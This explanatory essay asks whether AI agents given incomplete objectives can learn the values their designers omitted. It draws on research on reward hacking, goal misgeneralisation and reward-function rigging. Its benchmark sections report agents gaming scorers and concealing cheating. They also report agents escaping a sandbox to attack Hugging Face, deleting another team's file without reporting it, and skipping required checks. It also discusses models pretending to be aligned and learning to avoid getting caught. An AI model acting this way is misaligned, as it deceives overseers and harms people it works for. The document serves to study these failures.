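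Real agents may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A reward capped at 200 gigabytes isn't strictly increasing, although an agent may still delete contracts to reach the cap. An agent that stops on Friday doesn't optimise without end. And some improvements require no sacrifice, such as deleting a duplicate installer. The theorem also doesn't establish when the decline will begin. An agent starting from (36, 64) can make some deletions before it does harm, but one starting from (64, 36) does harm with its first deletion.

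### What a busy scheduler leaves out

An agent also has limited computing time. AERA ranks its jobs by priorities derived from the drives its programmer specified, so a value missing from those drives produces no goal of its own and doesn't raise the priority of any job.

The omission also weakens AERA's check for conflicts. Before AERA commits to a sub-goal, it looks for predictions that the sub-goal would cause an existing goal to fail. If nobody wrote a drive to protect sole copies, losing one makes no existing goal fail, so AERA could predict the loss correctly and still go ahead.

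Writing the drive doesn't fully solve the problem. Nivel and colleagues wanted the system to be able to postpone or discard some of its primary objectives when resources run short. One measure they list is to "lower the priority of some drives", which delays or cancels their sub-goals. In describing this measure, they make no exception for drives that are constraints.

In the earlier example, the office agent's drive to avoid complaints had a weight of 0.3, which gave its sub-goal a likelihood of 0.216. Suppose that sub-goal is to ask colleagues about their drafts. If the overloaded agent cuts the drive's weight to 0.1, the likelihood falls to 0.072. AERA also ignores anything whose likelihood is below a threshold, which it can raise when overloaded. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would no longer consider asking colleagues about their drafts.

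Nivel and colleagues present these measures as a way for a system to keep working when resources are scarce, though their interview agent didn't use them. Although they neither drew nor tested this conclusion about alignment, their design suggests that a system like this would always neglect omitted values and would be most likely to neglect its low-priority constraints when it was busiest. On the drive, that could be Friday afternoon, when the agent is also most likely to delete things in a hurry.

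### Limiting the agent's impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and assume that U and C are smooth, that U is concave (it has diminishing returns) and that C is convex (each further increase uses at least as many resources as the last).

One remedy is to make the agent leave unchanged every attribute the objective omits. The objective must then measure the value of the attributes it includes, given the current levels of the others. Under these conditions the score equals the true value, so anything that raises the score helps the principal.

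In the original example, however, this agent can't help. If b must stay at 64 and a + b can't exceed 100, a must stay at 36. The agent can help only if some resources are going to waste, or if it can trade one mentioned attribute for another. Suppose the drive starts at (36, 44), with the other 20 units taken up by junk. The agent can then clear the junk and reach (56, 44), which raises the true value from 12.6 to 14.1. It can't raise a any further because the drive is full and b must stay at 44.

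The main objection is that the agent must protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it. Researchers have therefore tried to limit an agent's overall effect on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), whose work Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell review, propose penalizing an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had never existed.

But such a penalty depends on how one measures the difference. Suppose the office agent gains 1 point for each gigabyte it frees and loses 0.01 points for each file it changes. Deleting 1,000 duplicates that take up 5 gigabytes scores 5 − 10 = −5, while deleting the only copy of a 5-gigabyte video scores 4.99. Counting what people can no longer recover would be a better measure, and would protect the video, but it would also block erasures that the law requires. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of the trauma patients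 and the vase shows that whether a side effect matters depends on the circumstances. A designer who wants to weight side effects by their importance has to specify that importance, which was the original difficulty.

Rough limits on impact, such as archiving items for a month before deleting them, are still useful because they don't require a list of everything people value.

### Changing the objective along the way

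The other remedy is for the principal to keep revising the objective. At regular intervals, the principal checks the state of the world and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off.

This doesn't help against the worst possible agent. Between two checks, such an agent could gain a tiny amount of a mentioned attribute by destroying a vast amount of an unmentioned one, so the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, which means it may sacrifice unmentioned attributes, but everything it takes from them goes towards its objective.

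If the agent is efficient and the objective can include only J attributes, the principal should choose the J with the highest sensitivities at that moment, meaning those that add the most value per unit of resources. Near the current state, any increase in the agent's score then also increases the true value. This guarantee holds only while the sensitivities differ enough for the principal to choose between attributes, and it ends once the J + 1 highest are equal.

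The agent must also move slowly enough between checks. In the example, the sensitivity of a at (36, 64) is 1/(2√36) = 0.083 and that of b is 1/(2√64) = 0.063, so the manager is right to reward free space. If the agent moves 10 units between checks, a rises to 46 and then to 56, where the true value is about 14.12. The manager sees that b now matters more and changes the objective. If the agent moves 40 units between checks, a reaches 76 before the first check, and the true value has dropped to 13.6.

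Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, whereas either one alone guarantees only an improvement. At each check, the principal mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. But the principal must then meet the requirements of both remedies.

Their model makes supervision easier than it is in an office. The principal sees the whole state of the world at every check, while the manager may not learn about the missing contracts for months. The principal also has to know which attributes matter most, including those the objective leaves out. Someone who has never thought about sole copies can't put them in the objective at the next check. In the model, the agent can trade a back for b after a correction, but a new objective can't restore a lost contract that had no other copy.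 The agent also mustn't interfere with the principal's ability to change the objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. They leave uncertainty about preferences, human irrationality and disagreement among several principals to future work.

### How often current agents exploit the gaps

Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a long-known problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. (A system can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct, a separate problem called goal misgeneralisation.)

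The theorem's pattern of a rising score and a falling true value appeared in early experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the agents' model size, how finely they could control their actions, and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents typically earned a higher stated reward and a lower true one.

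The best comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

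In one run similar to the office example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
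| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This is a possible conflict of interest, and Gray Swan has a written policy for it.

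Some of the strongest models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding, which might suggest the opposite, because they trained agents directly on the flawed rewards, whereas Gray Swan tested finished models that had gone through much other training. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but developers can also train it not to exploit them. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests that a model's tendency to cheat can fall quickly between versions.

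Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 older models chances to skip checks, infer answers from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that scored them. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. By contrast, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid's instruction included only one attribute, passing the visible tests, and omitted the quality of the work.

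### Closing one gap at a time

When agents exploit a vague word in an instruction, defining the word works well. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program and is told that the game measures "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further games. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted them as part of its ability, so its use of the engine in the first 20 games is weak evidence that it knew it was cheating. Its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse, since a player who thought engines were allowed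 would have little reason not to mention using one.

An explicit prohibition was less effective in a larger study of cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as searching the internet for published solutions. The pass rate alone therefore overstated their ability by more than half.

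The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. This partly resembles what happens in the theorem when a designer adds one attribute to the objective while others are still missing. But the agents had read the rules they were breaking, so missing attributes can't fully explain the cheating.

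All five leading models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. It used a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

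Many such studies have trouble detecting cheating, since both people and language models can misjudge whether it happened. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark can also test whether a general instruction against cheating prevents exploits that the instruction doesn't describe. This matters for the office agent because a manager who hasn't thought of sole copies can't specifically forbid deleting them. But the benchmark can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

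Agents have also exploited gaps outside their test environments. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Ordinary users mostly describe less dramatic trouble, and they seem to complain far more about agents doing too much than about agents cheating on tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, sorted by a language model. It labels 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. It rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints,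 and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a routine clean-up, so the collection can't show how often agents do damage.

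## Can experience teach a system the values its designers left out?

An office manager may never think to mention files that have no other copy, but the agent works with the manager's files, colleagues and complaints every day, and these provide evidence of what people want. With enough of it, the agent might discover the missing values.

### Evidence a working agent comes across

Corrections are the most direct evidence. If a designer writes, "Please put those drafts back, and don't move our files while a project is open," the agent learns a rule nobody had given it. *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, distinguishes two kinds of correction. Users can tell the memory system directly what to change, or they can correct the agent in the middle of a task, which the system then has to detect from the conversation. These mid-task corrections can reveal constraints the user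 had never stated.

However, people don't correct an agent very often. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the preferences people state outright as informative but sparse, so designers often infer preferences from behaviour as well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that designers can treat many kinds of behaviour as choices that reveal what someone values, including demonstrating a task, preferring one result to another, pushing a robot away and switching it off.

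A common assumption is that people choose noisily, but choose an option more often the better it is for them. Suppose the agent archives a contract, and restoring it would cost the manager effort worth 1. If the contract is worth v to the manager, one version of this assumption gives

P(restore) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − v)).

A manager who values the contract at 4 restores it 95% of the time, while one who values it at 0 does so 27% of the time. If the agent considers these two values equally likely, seeing the manager restore the contract raises the probability that the manager values it at 4 from 50% to 78%.

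The agent can also learn from choices that people made before it arrived, because those choices shaped what it finds. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she had walked carelessly, she would most likely have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

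Their method considers every sequence of past actions that could have led to the present state s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of those sequences:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past sequence ending in s₀ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely, and adds the inferred reward to the stated one. The researchers compared this robot in small simulated worlds with one that followed the stated reward literally, one that avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making future states unreachable:

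| Test | Literal | Avoids change | Keeps options open | Infers from surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Go round a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pick apples without a request | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the train running without a request | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Go round a vase that Alice never passes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

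The robot that avoided change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the fourth test, the train needed a new battery every ten steps. One battery was already gone and the train was still running, so the robot that inferred Alice's preferences concluded that she wanted the train to run and supplied another battery. A general rule against side effects would have ruled out supplying the battery.

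The last test shows when the surroundings reveal nothing. The vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly take, so it would have survived whether or not she cared. (The robot passed this test too when the researchers left it uncertain about where Alice had started, because she might then have had to walk around the vase.)

The same distinction matters on the shared drive. Suppose colleagues clear out old files every spring, and if nobody cares about the 2015 contracts, there is a 1/2 chance each spring that colleagues will delete them. Unwanted contracts would then have a 1/8 chance of surviving three springs. If the agent started at even odds that someone wants the contracts, their survival raises that probability to 8/9. If nobody has ever cleared the drive, the probability stays at 1/2.

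Shah and colleagues gave their robot a complete account of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features, neither of which an office agent would have. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of these inputs with learned models and reproduced a skill in a simulated physical environment from a single observed state. Evidence from the surroundings still tends to favour leaving things as they are, but the manager has asked for a change. The method would also miss things that people value but have never had to protect. For example, nobody arranged for the air to contain oxygen, so the method wouldn't infer that people want to breathe.

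Finally, the agent may receive reward, such as ratings, thanks or fewer complaints. Reward is often more frequent than corrections and easier to use in training, but it reflects only what the people giving it have noticed.

### When nobody complains

AERA builds new models only to explain surprises, so it can violate a value its designers left out without learning anything about that value. Suppose an office agent built on AERA has a drive to free space and nothing in its seed about sole copies. It deletes the only copy of a contract and correctly predicts that this will free 3 megabytes. Because the result doesn't surprise it, the agent builds no new model.

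AERA can learn from things that don't happen. Nivel and colleagues explain that if AERA predicts an event and finds no evidence of it by the deadline, it records that the event didn't occur. But it must have predicted the event first, so an agent that never expected anyone to open the contract won't register that nobody can.

A year later, the lawyers ask for the deleted contract. If the agent has a drive to avoid complaints and had predicted a quiet week, its prediction fails and it looks for a cause. It searches only the events collected since it made that prediction, and the deletion happened long before, so it might attribute the complaint to Tuesday's server restart. This example is an inference from the learning rule, not an experiment that Nivel and colleagues ran. The same reasoning applies to other systems that change only in response to errors or rewards, if none of those errors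 or rewards depend on the omitted value.

The evidence may also arrive too late. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to chop trees in a simulated world that never reset, so the agent learned while it worked. Trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first the agent chopped badly, and any improvement earned it more reward. It became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the world, earned almost nothing for a long time, and only then learned to leave some standing. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover, which is more like losing a contract.

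Designers can connect an omitted value to something the agent monitors, even without knowing what the value is. It may be enough to have the agent predict whether colleagues will ask for each file it archives, and to send them a list of those files. Sending the list also changes what the agent should conclude from silence. In the earlier example, if the manager knows that the agent archived the contract and doesn't restore it, the probability that the contract matters falls from 50% to 6%. If there is only a 10% chance that the manager has noticed, the probability falls only to 48%. An agent that treats the two cases alike will assume that the manager approves of something the manager probably doesn't know about.

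Language-model agents can also predict complaints they have never received, because their training text covers lawsuits and lost files. They are therefore unlikely to lack all evidence of values that many people share and write about, but the training text helps less with a value specific to one office.

### Behaviour that fits many goals

Even plentiful evidence can support several conclusions. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, Armstrong (2020) imagines an agent that has learned to go through mazes to a red door, which was always the only red object in the maze. It now enters a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training is consistent with a reward for reaching red doors, any door, or any red object. Every training run ended when it reached the door, so the agent also can't tell whether its designers wanted it to arrive there or to stay.

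Armstrong's agent would visit both the door and the window, in an order that depends on the layout and on which goal seems more likely. If the run then continues, any reward for arriving has either already been earned or was never available, so the agent should stay beside whichever object is more likely to be the right one. It should also be willing to give up some reward for the chance to ask which one is right.

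The office agent has a similar problem if the manager has approved deleting 200 old installers. The approval might mean that the manager doesn't mind losing old files, large files, or files that anyone can download again. A 2015 contract is old, but nobody can download it again. The agent can't satisfy every interpretation here because it has to either delete the contract or keep it, though archiving it comes close.

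Weighing several possible goals, as Armstrong's agent does, is safer than committing to the most likely one. But Armstrong acknowledges that this is reliable only under certain conditions, one of which is that the true goal must be among the candidates and must not start with an unfairly low probability. An agent that has never considered that sole copies might matter fails this condition, however carefully it weighs other goals.

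More observation doesn't necessarily help, because people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that represents what the person wants and p is a *planner* that turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some p would produce that behaviour from R, so the behaviour alone doesn't determine what the person wants. A manager who deletes a contract may have wanted it gone, or may have wanted to keep it and clicked on the wrong file.

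One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that these absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always chooses the worst option.

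We can't even distinguish what someone wants from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe a person who wants the opposite and acts against those wants. Describing this reversed pair takes hardly any extra code.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify when and how much the person errs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify effects like these. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture with supporting arguments. Their formal results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is short.

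Their example is a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. Her call could serve either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has those two cards.

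We could watch Alice on other evenings, such as when she knows what Bob holds, but we would still rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions constantly and mostly agree on them. An agent needs them too, but can't derive them from observation alone.

This result is less discouraging for language models than it might seem. A model that has learned from human writing can usually explain why accidentally deleting the wrong file doesn't express a preference. Writing is also behaviour, so the result still applies to it. The developers settle the question by training the model to reproduce people's judgments about one another, and that decision is itself a normative assumption. It seems a good one, but it also gives the model the blind spots people share.

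### When correct feedback teaches the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when designers reward exactly what they want. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that happened to match the intended one during training.

In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, another player always knew the order, so the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, though it could see that it was losing points.

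In another experiment, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

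Needless questions also appeared without any further training. The researchers showed a language model, Gopher, ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before solving a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" An office agent whose first ten jobs all required a question might also start asking when it doesn't need to.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more worrying possibility. A system that does what its designers intend and one that only pretends to, because it expects a penalty otherwise, would behave identically in training, so feedback on behaviour can't favour one over the other.

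Those systems are now old, but the problem persists, and researchers understand its patterns better. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran something close to Armstrong's thought experiment. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents had the same target throughout, while others were trained on one target and then another. After training, they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which object it reached first.

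The agents' choices followed patterns. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and could then predict which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which suggests that such an agent would go to the blue door before the red window. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history alone, using a model with only a few variables.

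Two of their findings bear on whether later experience can add a missing value. What agents learned to value in the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second goal didn't involve it. And when both goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Similarly, an agent that first earns reward for deleting old files, and later for deleting old files that have a backup, may keep valuing "old" and learn little about "has a backup". These were small networks in simple mazes, so the analogy is only suggestive, but it supports including important values early.

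The usual remedy is to train on situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior, as the longer games did for the apple collectors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to do well in the situations where they fall furthest short of the best possible result. In one test, a mouse uses keys to open chests. If it can reach only three chests but carries more than three keys, it probably values keys for their own sake. For the office agent, a useful practice drive would contain old files that matter and new ones that don't. But designers who haven't thought of sole copies may never create a situation that exposes the error.

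### How far does a correction reach?

Corrections in plain English are ambiguous too, because people rarely say when a correction applies. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions.

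The researchers compared the situations in which the user's instruction was warranted with those each note covered. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a variation, the user said only to "prioritize speed here". Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied this to the task at hand, and at least 77% of each model's notes turned it into a standing goal.

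The lesson then affected much more serious decisions. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of simulated high-stakes tasks. With their own notes, they did so in 35% to 81%, depending on the model and task type.

Storing each correction with the conditions under which it applies, as *MindMemOS* proposes, should help. But Liang and colleagues also tested agents that had the original conversation instead of a note, so no rewording had broadened the instruction. The same two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases. So an agent can have an exact record of an instruction and still apply it where it doesn't belong.

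### Choosing which manager to learn from

An agent that learns its objective while it works can also affect what it learns. Suppose the office has a lenient manager, who lets the agent delete anything old, and a strict one, who allows only verified duplicates. The agent adopts the standard of whichever manager it asks. There are many old files, so a week's work scores 10 under the lenient standard but only 1 under the strict one.

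An agent that maximizes its score under whatever standard it ends up with will ask the lenient manager, even if doing so takes an extra hour. The delay lowers the score by 1 point under either standard, and 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Yet if either standard were fixed, the agent would score higher without the delay.

These numbers come from an example in Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, in which a child asks either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. They represent learning as a rule P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function after a history h of actions and observations. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over what might happen. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts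 about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but can't alter it. Formally, some rule η must assign reward functions to possible worlds μ so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Whether the agent's learning meets these definitions depends on what it believes about the managers:

| What the agent believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
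|---|---|---|
| Both managers follow the same policy, equally likely to be lenient or strict | None, since both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each manager is independently equally likely to be lenient or strict | Can change the answer, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| One is lenient, the other is strict, and the agent knows which | Determines the answer | Riggable |

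Armstrong and colleagues show that the middle case isn't entirely safe. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. The average reward function stays the same, but the program can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

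A riggable agent may also avoid learning. Suppose it knows that both managers are strict, but treats the standards as equally likely until it asks. It values deleting everything old at 0.5 × 10 = 5, and asking first at only 1. Armstrong and colleagues observed this in a small simulated world. The agent expected 4.9 points for going straight to the banker's money, but scored −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent with an uninfluenceable version of the same process scored 0.9.

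That version used a counterfactual. An agent told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write them itself. It loses that reason if it is told to follow the instructions that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had switched it on, because nothing it does now can change them. In the office, the agent could follow the standard the records department would have set if the agent had never contacted anyone.

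This works only if designers can define "the records department" and "would have set" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for on-the-job learning, where people expect to keep changing the agent's standards as they notice mistakes.

The theory concerns agents that predict what they will be told and plan around it, which few deployed systems are known to do. But a system can influence its own feedback without planning to. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Similarly, suppose an office agent keeps training on its manager's approvals and happens to send some requests late on Fridays, when the manager approves everything unread. Training could reinforce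 sending requests then, without the agent ever intending to avoid scrutiny.

### Too little shaping or too much

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, describes a dilemma about how long experience should keep shaping what an agent wants. In the designs he considers, one learning process updates the agent's beliefs and another updates its desires to fit its reward more closely. For example, if a colleague tells the agent that the contracts have moved to another server, only its beliefs change.

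If the second process runs long enough, the agent's desires also come to fit the reward's mistakes. Suppose the office agent loses points for each complaint. It may first learn to be careful with people's files, then learn that people who have left the company don't complain, and stop being careful with their files.

Stopping the process early avoids some of this, but the result then depends on what the agent happened to learn first. The agent's concepts also keep changing after its desires stop changing. It may have learned to protect "files that people need" when these were mostly documents in folders. If the company later switches to live reports that draw on hundreds of old spreadsheets, the agent has to decide which spreadsheets count. A person could consult their own sense of what matters, but Byrnes doubts that the agent would have an equivalent.

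There may be no safe point in between to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early can help because a system often learns the simple, correct pattern before it fits the noise, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect that here. "Don't mislead the manager" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading the manager", and the second is more closely tied to how the manager reacts, so the agent may well learn it first.

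One response is to stop only some of the updates. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion around others and don't unlearn it when they are alone, even though hurting someone absent has no immediate downside for them. An office agent could likewise update its values only after jobs that colleagues had checked. That would prevent unnoticed deletions from counting as successes, but colleagues could still approve something they had misunderstood. Byrnes has since said that limiting updates isn't central to explaining human kindness.

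Critics object that Byrnes underrates what current language models can do. The models often judge unfamiliar moral questions sensibly, perhaps because much of morality comes from culture, which people have written down at length. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine here, and he thinks this is because they imitate human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to shape future models more, and he thinks a later kind of AI may not imitate people at all. An office agent built on a language model starts with some understanding of why the only copy of a file matters, but further training that rewards it for gigabytes freed could weaken that understanding.

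## Can learning on the job make a well-behaved system worse?

An agent that behaves well at first may behave worse after a few months of learning, even if nobody attacks it or changes its instructions. *Drift* is the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from what its designers intended. It can happen when developers train the model further, when the agent saves a bad lesson in its notes, or when it learns from people who reward it for pleasing them rather than helping them.

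### What further training does to old behaviour

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small open models on mathematics or programming problems. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour that the training wasn't meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and accepting shutdown. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. The two methods had very different side effects:

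| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, up or down | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Scores that clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Scores that stayed within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The remaining scores were too uncertain to classify. Supervised fine-tuning had its largest effects on safety and on what the researchers call controllability, which includes accepting correction and not seeking power. They measured controllability with multiple-choice questions, so those results may not reflect how a model acts when someone tries to stop it.

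The changes were split about evenly between improvements and losses, so the averages measure how much behaviour changed, not how much worse it became. But one score moved by 26 points, and a developer who had tested that model before training could no longer rely on the earlier result.

Training a model for one purpose can disrupt weights that also serve another, as in catastrophic forgetting. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, add that a model learns good behaviour from far less data than it saw in its original training on general text. Further training can therefore move it back towards its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning probably disrupts a model less because it strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on answers it would never have written.

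However, the comparison somewhat favoured reinforcement learning, because Elcock and colleagues ran it with a learning rate a quarter to a half as high and with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They also ran each combination of model, method and task only once.

Stopping the training early is unlikely to solve the problem. One model's score for following instructions had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first check, and by 11.8 at the end. Other behaviours got worse early and then partly recovered.

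Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve good behaviour either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses *misevolution* to mean an agent's self-improvement leading to unintended harm. The researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a reinforcement learning method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All of these models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

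### Staying close to the original model

Developers can penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Elcock and colleagues did this by adding a term to the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + β × E_x[D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

L_SFT is the ordinary training error. π_θ(·|x) gives the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to possible next words after the input x, and π_ref(·|x) gives those of a frozen copy of the original. E_x is an average over inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

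D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / Q(z))

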